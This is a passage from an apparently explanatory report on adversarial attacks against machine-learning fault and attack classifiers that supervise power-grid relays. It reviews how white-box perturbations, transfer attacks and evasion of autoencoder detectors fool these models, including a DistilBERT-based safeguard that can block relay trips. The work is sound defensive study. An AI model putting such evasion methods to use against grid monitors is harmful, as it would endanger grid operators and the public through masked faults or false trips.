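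Saber and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. They added correctly labelled examples of successful attacks to the training data and trained each model for ten more rounds. They report that all four models became significantly better at recognising the attacks and still recognised real faults accurately. In a real-time simulation, a retrained perceptron identified an adversarial attack in under 2 milliseconds. However, they used the same method to generate the attacks for training and testing. The paper names two other well-known methods but does not test them, so the improvement may not extend to attacks made with other methods.

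The test network was a simulated medium-voltage microgrid fed by 2-megavolt-ampere generators, and the attacks targeted one relay on one line. The simulation included measurement noise but no lost packets, variable delays or clock errors between the two ends of the line. Clock errors can make a differential relay trip without any attacker, and a model trained only on faults and forgeries might put such an event in either class.

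A plain differential relay would have tripped on the ordinary forgeries, so fooling the classifier only removes a safeguard. A classifier that decides by itself when to trip would be more worrying, because the attacker would only have to fool the classifier. Saber and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

### An earlier attack on an overcurrent relay

Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, had already attacked a different kind of detector, an autoencoder protecting an instantaneous overcurrent relay, which trips when the current exceeds a fixed setting. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. When trained on legitimate measurements, it reconstructs similar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests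 an attack. Training it requires no examples of attacks, which are rare.

The simulated grid had three substations that connected a power plant to the wider system over four transmission lines. Without the autoencoder, two simple attacks on the current measurements each tripped a line. The autoencoder detected every one of these attacks and raised no false alarms. The team then gave the attacker full access to the autoencoder's structure and parameters and let it alter the measurements that reached the relay. The attacker knew little about the substation and had no recorded data from it, but its attacks escaped detection every time and still made the relay operate.

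Some versions of the attack failed, which led Khaw and colleagues to recommend that utilities keep substation details and model parameters confidential. Confidentiality would not help much against the attackers they had in mind, such as a disgruntled employee or someone who had helped install the system.

The autoencoder in this study raises an alarm, and the paper does not describe it as blocking the trip. If it only raises an alarm, the line trips whether or not the attacker fools it. Fooling it hides the attack, because operators see a line trip, apparently for a fault, and get no warning that the measurements were false. A utility could connect the alarm to a blocking circuit. That would be closer to the arrangement Saber and colleagues studied, but it would also allow the model to block the trip for a real fault.

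The two papers seem to disagree about the fast gradient sign method, a widely used technique that uses a model's parameters to work out which way to push each input. Khaw and colleagues call it "ineffective" in industrial control systems and smart grids, but they base this on other papers and did not test it themselves. A year later, Saber and colleagues used it to fool a perceptron almost every time.

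Much of the difference comes from what the altered data had to do. Saber and colleagues started with forged data that already tripped the relay, and their models chose between two labels, so the perturbation only had to push the data across the boundary from "attack" to "fault". An autoencoder has no such labels, so the attacker has to make the whole signal resemble something the network can reconstruct, while keeping the current above the relay's setting. The differential relay's model classifies a single window after the relay has signalled a trip, but the autoencoder checks successive windows as measurements stream in, so a signal that passes in one window may look wrong in the next.

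Saber and colleagues also adapted the technique, repeating it up to five times and checking each result against the relay's trip rule, which the standard version does not do. It still failed about nine times in ten against the residual network. The claim that gradient methods do not work in this field is too broad, but it may be right for autoencoders, since neither team attacked the other's type of model.

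### Losing one line and losing two

Both studies end when the relay operates. The consequences depend on how much power the line was carrying and where else that power can flow.

Take three identical lines that together carry 1,200 megawatts (MW) from a group of power stations to a city. Each line has a limit of 700 MW. When a line opens, its share moves to the others almost at once:

| Lines in service | Power on each line | Share of the limit |
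|---|---|---|
| Three | 400 MW | 57% |
| Two | 600 MW | 86% |
| One | 1,200 MW | 171% |

The first false trip changes nothing for the city. The remaining lines work harder but stay within their limits. This is what the N-1 rule requires: a grid with N pieces of equipment in service must be able to lose any one of them without overloading the rest or cutting off customers. For n equal lines with a limit L, the power T that they can safely carry with k lines lost is:

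T ≤ (n − k) × L

With one line lost, the limit is 1,400 MW, so a flow of 1,200 MW satisfies the rule with 200 MW to spare. Losing a second line lowers the limit to 700 MW, which the same flow exceeds by 500 MW.

The rule also applies after the first loss. The two remaining lines carry 600 MW each, which is within their limits, but losing another would overload the last one. Operators therefore have to reduce the total flow to 700 MW, the most one line can carry, usually by raising generation near the city and lowering it at the far end. This takes minutes, so two false trips in the same second would put 1,200 MW on the last line, while two trips a day apart may harm no one.

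If each line has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trip in a given hour, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the three lines trip falsely in the same hour is about three in a trillion. That figure does not apply if an attacker causes the trips, because they are then no longer independent. The attacker still needs access to the data of at least two lines. If a utility used the same supervising model on all three lines, one stolen copy might help an attacker prepare for all of them, but Saber et al. and Khaw et al. each tested an attack on only one line.

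An attacker could also wait for a natural outage. If lightning strikes one line and its relay correctly disconnects it, a single false trip on a second line has the same effect as two false trips, provided it happens before operators have reduced the flow. During a storm, the false trip would also look as if the weather had caused it.

Planners do study the loss of two elements, and some grids can withstand many such losses. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), published by the reliability body for western North America, says planners typically consider the loss of one or two elements, so it counts events with three or more outages separately. It recorded 14 of these in the West in the last quarter of 2025. If a grid can survive any two losses, an attacker would need to cause three at once or wait for equipment to fail.

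The spare capacity that absorbs a false trip also varies from year to year. Summarizing NERC's review of grid performance in 2025, the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that new risks are "reducing the margin for error". Breakdowns made conventional generators unavailable 9.2 percent of the time, compared with a historical norm of 7 to 8 percent. Operators who have to reduce the flow on a damaged route need generation elsewhere to replace that power, and more breakdowns leave less generation available.

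### How often protection trips needlessly

False trips are common even without attackers. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 19,370 operations of protection systems on North America's large grids in 2024, of which 1,085 were misoperations. That is 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020, and the number of misoperations was the lowest in five years. The rate differed widely between regions:

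| Regional body | Operations, 2024 | Misoperations, 2024 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPCC (Northeast) | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| ReliabilityFirst (Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic) | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| MRO (Midwest) | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| WECC (West) | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| SERC (Southeast) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| Texas RE (Texas) | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |

A high misoperation rate does not always mean worse protection. In the Northeast, misoperations rose while total operations fell, and NERC attributes part of that fall to better conditions and tree management. Fewer real faults mean fewer correct trips, which raises the rate even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Flooding also caused an unusual number of misoperations there. In ReliabilityFirst's region, annual misoperations have fallen by about half from 277 in 2016. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach,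 and Collaboration*, Bernhagen projected that the Midwest's 2025 rate would be similar to its 2024 rate.

These totals combine needless trips with failures to trip and slow trips. WECC separates them for the last quarter of 2025, when it recorded 53 misoperations. Six of these, about 11 percent, were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. Most of the other 47 were probably needless trips, although they could include a failure to trip when there was no fault. This agrees with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's finding that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category, but one quarter in one region is a small sample. WECC also says that the six were more than usual and considers them more severe than needless trips.

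Needless trips also make up a larger share of recorded misoperations than of all relay errors. Under NERC's standard, owners do not count a relay's failure to detect a fault if another relay on the line clears it properly, but they do count a needless trip by either relay. A relay that would fail to detect a fault may also go unnoticed for years, until a fault occurs, while a needless trip opens a breaker and someone has to explain it.

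The frequency of needless trips is also a reason not to treat each one as a serious danger. If only half of the 1,085 misoperations in 2024 were needless trips, there were about one and a half a day. Yet NERC's event-analysis process recorded only 60 transmission-related events that year that met its criteria for size or type. Grids withstand nearly all of their false trips, as the N-1 rule intends. False trips could be the main danger only if they combined with each other or with something else.

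### Hidden failures and spreading outages

There is good evidence that protection misoperations and grid disturbances sometimes combine. NERC found misoperations in 34 of the 60 reportable events in 2024, or 57 percent, and in 46 of 70 the year before. These shares are high partly because an outage that protection handles correctly is less likely to grow large enough to be reported. But this also supports the argument, since it means that a protection mistake makes a disturbance more likely to become a reportable event. ReliabilityFirst also says that misoperations tend to make the effects of transmission outages worse. Neither body separates needless trips from failures to trip in these findings, so they do not show which did more harm.

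Protection engineers explain much of this with the idea of a hidden failure, a defect in a protection system that has no effect until something else happens nearby. A relay that is set too sensitively may work normally for years. When a neighbouring line trips, more current flows through the relay's line, and the relay mistakes the increase for a fault and disconnects a healthy line just when it is needed to carry the extra current.

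In the three-line example, suppose lightning strikes the first line and its relay correctly disconnects it. The flow on the second line rises from 400 to 600 MW, which is within its limit. But if that line's relay has a hidden failure that makes it trip at 550 MW, the line opens too. The third line now carries all 1,200 MW. It may sag into a tree as it heats up, or its relay may disconnect it because the heavy load resembles a distant fault, and in either case the city loses the whole route.

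Hidden failures make double outages far more likely than they would be if false trips were independent. If each surviving relay has a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly when a neighbour is lost, about 2 percent of single outages will become double ones. Under the earlier assumption of independence, the chance that one of the survivors would trip in the same hour was about two in a million.

Many defects of this kind cause misoperations. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39 percent of the misoperations in its region to human errors, such as wrong settings, faulty wiring and test switches left open, and another 44 percent to failed components. It classifies the rest as "unknown" or "other", and considers the unexplained ones especially likely to recur because nobody has found the defect. A line with a disabled or badly set relay can look normal on every display until a disturbance reaches it.

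Like a relay with a hidden failure, a classifier that adversarial perturbations can fool passes its ordinary tests and operates correctly until particular inputs expose the weakness. A relay's hidden failure needs a disturbance to expose it, but an attacker can supply the classifier's input at any time. The attacker can also use hidden failures in relays without knowing where they are. A single false trip on a heavily loaded line raises the current on neighbouring lines, and if one of their relays has a hidden failure, a second line may open without further action by the attacker.

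False trips could plausibly cause cascading failures, but the likelihood is uncertain. Saber and colleagues mention cascading failures as a possible result of their attack, but their simulation did not include one. Estimating the likelihood would require a model of a large grid, realistic rates of hidden failures and an attacker limited to a few communication links.

### Reclosing a healthy line

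The most practical objection is that a false trip is easy to undo. The line is undamaged, so nothing needs repair. Because most faults on overhead lines are brief, many transmission lines have automatic reclosing, which closes the breaker again after a pause, often of less than a second. If the false data have stopped by then, the line returns to service before anyone has acted.

This objection is convincing for a single false trip in a strong grid, and partly convincing when two lines trip. An overloaded line usually takes minutes to become dangerously hot, so if one of the two lost lines returns within seconds, the overloaded third line cools before it sags. But generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a second or two of losing most of their connection to it, and a relay that mistakes the overload for a fault may also act within seconds.

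The grid may no longer permit the breaker to close, either. As the first section explained, the power P between two points depends on the angle θ between their voltages. With n identical lines of reactance X in parallel, the relation becomes:

P = n × (V₁V₂/X) sin θ

If the same power flows through one line instead of three, sin θ must triple. An angle of 10 degrees with three lines in service becomes about 31 degrees with one. Many breakers have a synchronism check, which prevents them from closing when the angle across them is too large, because the sudden rush of power can damage generators. With a limit of 30 degrees, the check would keep both healthy lines out until operators reduced the flow.

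An attacker who still controls the communication link can also repeat the trip. Automatic reclosing schemes typically make one or a few attempts and then leave the breaker open until a person intervenes, so an operator has to decide whether the line is healthy. ReliabilityFirst warns against re-energising equipment quickly without a thorough diagnosis, a common habit that can lead to repeated misoperations. That advice is sound for ordinary defects, but following it after an attacker's false trip keeps a healthy line out of service longer.

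Short outages can do harm if there are enough of them. The disturbance behind WECC's figures for late 2025 included two events with 18 outages each. All of these outages lasted less than 17 minutes, yet the grid lost generation and customer load as well as transmission, and its frequency was unstable for 12 minutes. WECC's dashboard does not give a cause and contains no evidence of an attack or false trips.

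How soon an operator closes the breaker also depends on whether a detector, like the one Khaw and colleagues tested, raises an alarm. If it does, the operator has reason to distrust the measurements and can restore the line under protection that does not use them. If the attacker has fooled the detector, the operator sees only the relay's fault report and may send a crew to look for damage that does not exist.

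## The case that an uncleared fault is the main danger

WECC ranks failures to trip and slow trips above needless trips because they leave a fault on the grid for longer than the designers intended, and remote protection then has to clear it. This ranking concerns ordinary misoperations. Protection systems in the West operated 1,223 times in the last quarter of 2025. Six of that quarter's 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips, or about one for every 200 operations.

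WECC rated the quarter's misoperation rate of 4.3 percent as favourable because its indicator counts all misoperations alike. It attributed 17 misoperations to wrong settings, 11 to failed relays and 10 to mistakes staff left behind after working on the equipment. If 47 of the misoperations were needless trips, each of the other six would have to be about eight times as harmful as a needless trip for the six to do as much harm in total. Whether that is plausible depends on where the fault is and how long it lasts.

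### What happens while a fault continues

A fault current I flowing through a resistance R for a time t releases heat equal to I²Rt, so a fault that lasts 25 cycles instead of 5 releases five times as much heat if the current stays the same. In the extra time, an arc that would have left a scorch mark may burn through a conductor, and an arc inside an oil-filled transformer can rupture the tank. A fallen conductor stays live until the fault is cleared, so it can electrocute anyone who touches it or set fire to dry grass.

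Backup protection also disconnects healthy equipment. Suppose five lines meet at a substation, and the substation's breaker on one of them does not open when that line has a fault. Relays at the far ends of the other four lines have to cut off the current that reaches the fault through the substation. All five lines go out of service, along with everything the substation supplies. A masked fault can therefore disconnect as many healthy lines as several simultaneous false trips, after the fault has already caused damage.

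For the grid as a whole, the worst effect is that generators can fall out of step. Take one generator that feeds a large grid. Its turbine supplies a steady mechanical power Pm. The electrical power Pe that it delivers depends on the angle δ by which its rotor leads the grid's voltage, up to a peak Pmax:

Pe = Pmax sin δ

In normal operation the two powers balance at an angle δ₀, where Pmax sin δ₀ = Pm. A solid short circuit close to the generator makes the voltage collapse, so no power gets out. The turbine keeps pushing, and the rotor speeds up:

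(2H/ω) × d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here H is the inertia constant, the energy in the spinning machine divided by its power rating, and ω is the grid's frequency in radians per second, which is 377 at 60 hertz. With Pe at zero, the angle grows with the square of the time:

δ = δ₀ + (ωPm/4H) t²

After protection clears the fault, the generator delivers more power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor slows down. It has to lose all its extra speed before δ reaches π − δ₀. Beyond that angle it delivers less than the turbine supplies and speeds up again. Engineers find the limit by setting the energy that the rotor gains during the fault equal to the most that it can give back afterwards, a method called the equal-area criterion. If the network is the same after the fault as before it, the largest safe angle at clearing, δc, satisfies:

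Pm(δc − δ₀) = Pmax(cos δc + cos δ₀) − Pm(π − δ₀ − δc)

Dividing by Pmax and rearranging gives the angle, and the equation for δ then gives the time:

cos δc = (π − 2δ₀) sin δ₀ − cos δ₀

t = √(4H(δc − δ₀)/(ωPm))

A generator with an inertia constant H of 5 seconds, mechanical input power Pm of 0.8 and maximum electrical output Pmax of 2.0, with both powers as multiples of its rating, has an initial rotor angle δ₀ of 23.6 degrees and a critical clearing angle δc of 89.4 degrees. Protection has about 0.28 seconds, or 16.6 cycles, to clear the fault if the generator is to stay synchronized with the grid.

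The table's times for main and remote protection come from McDermott and colleagues. The breaker-failure time is only an illustration. A breaker-failure scheme waits until the first breaker should have opened, plus a margin, before it trips the surrounding breakers, which then take time to open. If the relay takes 2 cycles, each breaker takes 3 and the margin is 4, the fault lasts 12 cycles (2 + 3 + 4 + 3).

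| What clears the fault | How long the fault lasts | Rotor angle by then | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line's own relay and breaker | 5 cycles (0.08 s) | 30° | Stays in step |
| A breaker-failure scheme | 12 cycles (0.20 s) | 58° | Stays in step |
| Relays at neighbouring substations | 25 cycles (0.42 s) | 174° | Falls out of step |
| The most distant backup coverage | 60 to 90 cycles (1.0 to 1.5 s) | More than two full turns | Falls out of step |

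The breaker-failure scheme saves this generator with less than a tenth of a second to spare. If the generator were running at 1.2 instead of 0.8, the limit would drop to 0.16 seconds, and the scheme would be too slow. Halving H to 2.5 seconds would have nearly the same effect, lowering the limit to just under 0.20 seconds. Assuming an unchanged network is also optimistic, because clearing a fault usually takes a line out of service. If that lowers the peak transfer from 2.0 to 1.5, the limit becomes 0.24 seconds.

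In another respect, the example is pessimistic because it assumes the fault blocks all of the generator's power. Only a solid short circuit on all three conductors, close to the generator, does that. If the fault let through half of the normal peak power, this generator would stay in step however long the fault lasted. When a generator falls out of step, its own protection normally disconnects it, and a large grid should be able to withstand the loss. A wide outage becomes more likely if several power stations are close enough to the fault to fall out of step together.

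The faults that threaten synchronism also tend to be the easiest to recognise, because they draw very large currents. In simulated tests by Oelhaf and colleagues, detectors missed more faults as the fault resistance rose. High resistance limits the current, so the faults missed by chance are mostly ones that endanger people and property near the line but hardly disturb a distant generator. A model that can block a trip could also leave a severe fault uncleared, even when the relay has correctly recognised it.

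### Blocking a correct trip

Few utilities would let a classifier be the only detector on a line, so a classifier is more likely to mask a fault when it supervises a relay. In the line relay that Saber and colleagues attacked, a real fault stays on the line if the model mistakes it for an attack. Their attacks tried only to make the model mistake an attack for a real fault.

A later study, *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how often a supervising model might do this by accident. The team designed a safeguard for the differential relays that protect power transformers. When a relay calls for a trip, a small language model receives 20 milliseconds of current measurements from both sides of the transformer, written as text, and classifies them as a fault or an attack. If it outputs "attack",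 the safeguard can block the trip and alert the operator. The team compared three language models with ten other methods on about 50,000 simulated cases.

The best language model, DistilBERT, caught 97.62 percent of the attacks and would have blocked no real fault. Ten of the other twelve models would have blocked none either. The exceptions were a decision tree, which misjudged 0.2 percent of the faults, and naive Bayes, a very simple statistical method. The reported figure for naive Bayes is 22 percent, although its other scores imply about 14 percent.

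These results cover a narrow range of conditions. The simulated faults were of three types, the generators' output varied only between 350 and 360 megawatts, and the test cases came from the same simulations as the training cases. The data were also free of noise. Adding random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, about 3 percent of the signal's size, lowered DistilBERT's overall accuracy to 89.61 percent.

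That figure combines missed attacks with blocked faults, but the noise-free scores help set a lower bound on the blocked faults. They imply that about 7 percent of the cases were attacks. Even if DistilBERT had missed every attack under noise, that would explain only about 7 of the 10.4 percentage points of error. The remaining errors must have been real faults that it mistook for attacks, at least 3 percent of all the faults in the test. If it missed no attacks, the share of faults blocked was about 11 percent.

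Several other models, including a convolutional network, stayed above 99 percent at the same noise level, so a utility could avoid much of this problem by choosing a different model. Saber and colleagues also expect less noise from the high-grade instruments in modern substations. But the noise in their test was random, and an attacker would choose a change the model is sensitive to. Saber and colleagues discuss adversarial inputs that would make their safeguard treat an attack as a fault. They did not test whether someone could make it block the trip for a real fault, which would be the test most relevant to masked faults.

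The design can also fail even if the model is not fooled. It has two labels, "fault" and "attack", but someone might alter the measurements during a real fault. The "attack" label would then be accurate, and blocking the trip would still be the wrong response. Designers of such a safeguard have to decide what the relay should do when the data are false and the line may also be faulty.

Some researchers use classifiers to find masked faults. Abdelsamie, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Covert Intrusions*, consider an attacker who alters the measurements from the far end of a line so that its differential relay does not detect a real fault. Their detector compares the measurements from both ends with a physical model of the line. If the measurements do not fit the model and the relay remains inactive, a neural network checks whether there is a fault on that line before the detector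 declares an attack. In simulations of a 39-bus grid, ordinary disturbances and measurement noise did not mislead the detector. Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues, in *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays*, propose a detector for both false-tripping and fault-masking attacks.

An attacker who fooled the neural network in Abdelsamie and colleagues' detector would leave the grid with a relay that does not notice the fault, just as if the detector were not there. The network would not have created the danger, whereas a supervising model does when it blocks a correct trip.

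### Wrong fault types and zones

A fault can also go uncleared when a model detects it but identifies the wrong conductor or the wrong part of the network. If breakers acted on the model's output, they would disconnect a healthy zone and leave the faulted one connected, causing a false trip and a masked fault at once. If only a repair crew acted on it, the crew would go to the wrong place. If the fault were a fallen conductor that no relay had detected, someone could die because of the delay.

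Most adversarial tests on fault classifiers concern labels of this kind. In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) attacked multilayer perceptrons that assigned simulated faults to one of 11 types and one of four zones. They simulated the faults on a 13-node test feeder, a standard model of a small distribution network, and gave the attacker full access to the models. In *Smart Electrical grids Under the Lens of Adversarial Attacks*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment with the same figures, so the two papers count as one result.

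Efatinasab, Marchiori and colleagues (2024), in *FaultGuard*, used the same simulated data with a recurrent network, a kind that keeps track of the order of its inputs, and tried five methods of attack. The table compares these deliberate attacks with two later studies, one of deliberate and one of accidental errors:

| Study and task | What disturbed the data | Score on clean data | Score on disturbed data |
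|---|---|---|---|
| Ardito and colleagues, fault type | Adversarial perturbation | 46% | 5% |
| Ardito and colleagues, fault zone | Adversarial perturbation | 71% | 16% |
| Efatinasab and colleagues, fault type | Adversarial perturbation | 60% | 16% |
| Efatinasab and colleagues, fault zone | Adversarial perturbation | 96% | 47% |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement*, failed inverter switch | Deliberate replacement of some readings with old ones | 96.7% | 92.8% |
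| Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, fault type | Accidental loss of one conductor's measurements | F1 of 0.99 | F1 of 0.85 to 0.87 |

Under Ardito and colleagues' strongest attack, the models did worse than random guessing, which would get 9 percent of fault types and 25 percent of zones right. Random noise did far less damage than any of the attacks. But even without an attack, the fault-type models were wrong about half the time, so a utility could not let them choose which conductor to open. The attacks on fault type therefore apply to a use that would not exist. Efatinasab and colleagues' zone model, which scored 96 percent, is closer to something an operator might trust.

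Adversarial training also worked well on that model. Efatinasab and colleagues generated the training attacks with two methods, and the retrained zone model scored between 93 and 95 percent against all five attack methods, including the three not used in training. Saber and colleagues tested their retrained line-relay models only against the method that had produced the training examples, so the zone model's result is better evidence that the defence can carry over to new attack methods. The type model recovered to only 44 to 50 percent. A separate filter for suspicious data caught most attacks but judged only 11 percent of cases correctly against one of the more sophisticated methods in the zone task.

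Efatinasab and colleagues also report an 82 percent success rate for an attacker who has the data but no access to the fault-type model. They trained a second network to generate artificial measurements, and the model assigned these to 9 of the 11 fault types. The 82 percent is therefore the share of fault types that such an attacker could make appear on an operator's screen, not how often the attacker could change the label of a real fault.

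Neither team could have observed a masked fault, because their data has no label for a healthy network. The harm they describe is to power restoration, when operators send crews to the wrong zone or choose the wrong recovery action.

Wang and colleagues included a healthy class and 24 kinds of fault, but the faults were inverter switches that had stopped conducting. This distorts the inverter's output but does not produce a short-circuit current. Their method located the failed switch from a single measuring point in a simulated microgrid. Its accuracy stayed between 92.8 and 96.6 percent when they added a constant offset or noise, inserted old readings or replayed earlier data. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 92.0 to 80.1 percent in the hardest of these tests.

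The attacks in those tests were deliberate but crude, because they were not optimized to mislead the model. Wang and colleagues had also trained their model on the same four kinds of attack. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging for known kinds of tampering, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

Oelhaf and colleagues' robustness tests covered accidental errors, such as failed sensors and interrupted communication. The model they tested, a perceptron, combined 48 channels of measurements from eight relay locations and could output "no fault". Losing every current measurement, or every voltage measurement, hardly affected how well it identified the fault type. Losing the data for one conductor reduced performance much more, probably because the model compares the three conductors with one another. This weakness is a problem on lines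 where relays open only the faulted conductor.

The average error in fault location rose from 7.8 percent of the line's length to 20.6 percent without the currents, and to 15.9 percent without data from the middle substation. On a 40-mile line, losing the currents would increase the error from about 3 miles to about 8. A repair crew would notice the difference, but a relay usually has to detect only whether the fault is on its own line.

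No relay tripped and no breaker opened in any of the experiments in the table. Oelhaf and colleagues use relays only as measurement points. Their headline scores, like those of Wang and colleagues, summarise performance across all classes, so they do not distinguish a fault classified as healthy from one classified as the wrong type of fault. The first error could prevent a trip, while the second often would not matter.

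### Whether another relay would clear the fault

A protection engineer can object that the grid still has protection when a classifier is fooled. Important lines often have two relays, and if the second is a conventional one with its own measurements, it will clear the fault in about 5 cycles whatever the classifier outputs. Under NERC's standard, the classifier's failure would not count as a misoperation. In the stability example, the rotor would advance by about 6 degrees and swing back.

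The objection is sound if the second relay can trip the breaker even when the model blocks a trip. A utility that wants protection against false trips may not allow that, because forged measurements could then trip the line through the second relay. If the model can block both relays, one wrong output stops both from tripping the breaker.

A veto may also disable the next layer of protection. A breaker-failure scheme normally starts its timer when a relay orders a trip. If the model blocks that order from reaching the scheme, the timer never starts, and the fault continues until relays at neighbouring substations act. In the example, the fault would then last 0.42 seconds instead of 0.20, and the generator would fall out of step. Engineers could avoid this by letting the relay's original order start the timer, but an order caused by forged data would then open the surrounding breakers unless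 something else stopped it. Many schemes also check that current is still flowing, but a healthy line carrying load would pass that check.

The two relays may also share their measurements. In newer substations, one device can digitise the currents and voltages and send the same stream to several relays. In laboratory tests on real relay hardware, Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi (*Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems*, 2026) found that a conventional relay did not trip for a real fault when its only stream of measurements was false, and that it blocked itself when its inputs conflicted. A second relay on the same stream could fail in the same way, even if its internal rules were very different.

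That experiment used no learned model, so it also supports the sceptic's claim that an attacker with enough access can mask a fault without one. The classifier adds to the danger when the attacker can make only small changes to the data. Even then, a separate conventional relay that receives the same altered data still trips. Every relay on the line therefore fails only if the attacker changes the data much more or if a model can overrule all the relays.

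Mishchenko and colleagues tested a single relay without backup protection. They suggest, but did not test, giving the relay a separate signal from the device that takes the measurements and letting the relay at the other end of the line confirm the fault over another path. With both, the relay could still trip if its main data stream became unreliable.

Relays at neighbouring substations have their own instruments, so false data at one substation does not normally reach them. This makes it hard for an attacker to keep a fault uncleared indefinitely on a strong transmission network. A microgrid may have no such backup relays, and where inverters supply most of the power, the fault current may be too small for a distant relay to detect.

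An attacker who wants to mask a fault with an adversarial perturbation must wait for one to occur and cannot predict its location or resistance. The perturbation would have to work for many different faults, or the attacker would have to calculate it within a few milliseconds of the fault's start. Protection systems in WECC's region operated about 13 times a day in late 2025, but any one line may go months without a fault. A forecast of lightning along the line's route would narrow the wait to a few hours.

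## The case that hiding disturbances from operators is the main danger

A short circuit near a power station can throw its generators out of step within half a second, so relays have to clear it without human help. Other disturbances, which line relays do not correct, leave operators time to act. An overloaded line takes minutes to heat up and sag. The voltage across a region may sink gradually as demand rises and generators reach the limit of the support they can give. Groups of generators may swing against one another for several minutes, a little further each time.

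An operator who learns of such a disturbance early can often correct it. An attacker who fools the classifier that should report it does harm by delaying that correction, and the operator may do nothing until generators and lines start to disconnect automatically.

### How an oscillation grows

In an inter-area oscillation, the generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and then the two regions change places. Power surges back and forth over the lines between them. If the swing has size A₀ at the start, its size after t seconds is:

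A(t) = A₀ e^(−2πfζt)

Here f is the frequency of the oscillation and ζ is its damping ratio. The oscillation dies away if ζ is positive and grows if ζ is negative.

An oscillation of 0.25 hertz (one swing every four seconds) with a damping ratio of −1 percent doubles in size about every 44 seconds, so it grows to about 6.6 times its original size in two minutes. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,300 megawatts (MW) carries a steady 1,000 MW and starts to swing by 50 MW either way. Two minutes later the swing is 330 MW either way, and the flow peaks at 1,330 MW every four seconds. An operator who hears of the oscillation at once has nearly two minutes to act before the line exceeds its limit, so a two-minute delay uses up all of that time.

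The result is very sensitive to the damping:

| Damping ratio at 0.25 hertz | How the swing changes | Size after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halves every 9 seconds | Practically zero |
| −0.5% | Doubles every 88 seconds | 2.6 times |
| −1% | Doubles every 44 seconds | 6.6 times |
| −2% | Doubles every 22 seconds | 43 times |

A real oscillation does not keep growing at the same rate, because generator controls reach their limits or a line trips. Growing oscillations helped break up the western United States grid in August 1996.

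To detect an oscillation, software fits a sum of swings to a window of synchrophasor readings. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, write this as:

xᵢ(n) = Σₖ Rₖ,ᵢ Zₖⁿ + noise

The nth reading from PMU i is xᵢ(n). Rₖ,ᵢ gives the size and phase of swing k at that PMU, and the complex number Zₖ gives the swing's frequency and damping. A swing grows if the magnitude of Zₖ is greater than 1. In the example, with 30 readings a second, the magnitude is about 1.0005, and the swing grows by 6 percent each cycle. Instrument noise can hide a change this small, so the software needs several cycles of data, and five cycles take 20 seconds. Comparing Rₖ,ᵢ across PMUs then shows which regions are moving against each other.

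Slides on the Iberian blackout by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, list four ways for operators to improve the damping: changing the output of power plants, arranging trades that offset a cross-border flow, fixing the power on a direct-current link, and switching lines back in. Most of these reduce the flow over a long path or lower the path's reactance, which brings the voltage angles at its ends closer together. If a faulty power plant is driving the oscillation, the direct remedy is to correct or disconnect that plant. Operators therefore need to know both that an oscillation exists and what kind it is.

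### Attacks on event classifiers

Bahwal and colleagues attacked classifiers that use these fitted swings to distinguish the loss of a generator from the loss of a large load. They simulated 1,500 such events on a synthetic 500-bus grid with 95 PMUs and trained a logistic regression model and a gradient-boosted model. Both did well on unaltered data, and the gradient-boosted model was almost perfect.

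In the white-box test, the attacker could alter only some randomly chosen PMUs out of 95. Altering two or three was enough to bring either model's AUC close to zero. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so a value near zero means the attack had almost completely reversed the two labels. In a second test, the attacker knew how the software extracted the swings and had past data from the same grid, but did not know the classifier. Bahwal and colleagues describe the loss in that case as relatively modest, especially for the gradient-boosted model. Controlling more PMUs did not always help this attacker, because a change that fools one model may push another in the wrong direction.

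The attack could double the size or frequency of a swing at the altered PMUs, and the tests did not check whether those PMUs still agreed with their neighbours. The classifier had no label for a healthy grid, so the attack could disguise an event as another type but not hide it.

An operator would probably notice if a classifier confused the loss of a generator with the loss of a load. The grid's frequency falls when a generator is lost and rises when a load is lost, and any working frequency meter shows which has happened. Generators also respond to frequency automatically, whatever label the classifier gives. Bahwal and colleagues mention earlier white-box attacks on neural networks that classified PMU data as voltage events, frequency events, oscillations or no event. Making such a network output "no event" during an oscillation would be much closer to hiding a disturbance.

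Five years earlier, Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, had assumed a weaker attacker. Their target was a convolutional network that classified voltage recordings from three places on a simulated 9-bus grid. It distinguished between line energisation, capacitor bank energisation and faults with 99.5 percent accuracy. The attacker had no access to this network but used records of 150 past events to train a substitute that was 94 percent accurate. When the attacker altered the voltages by 7 percent of their scaled range, 76 percent of the samples designed to fool the substitute also fooled the real network.

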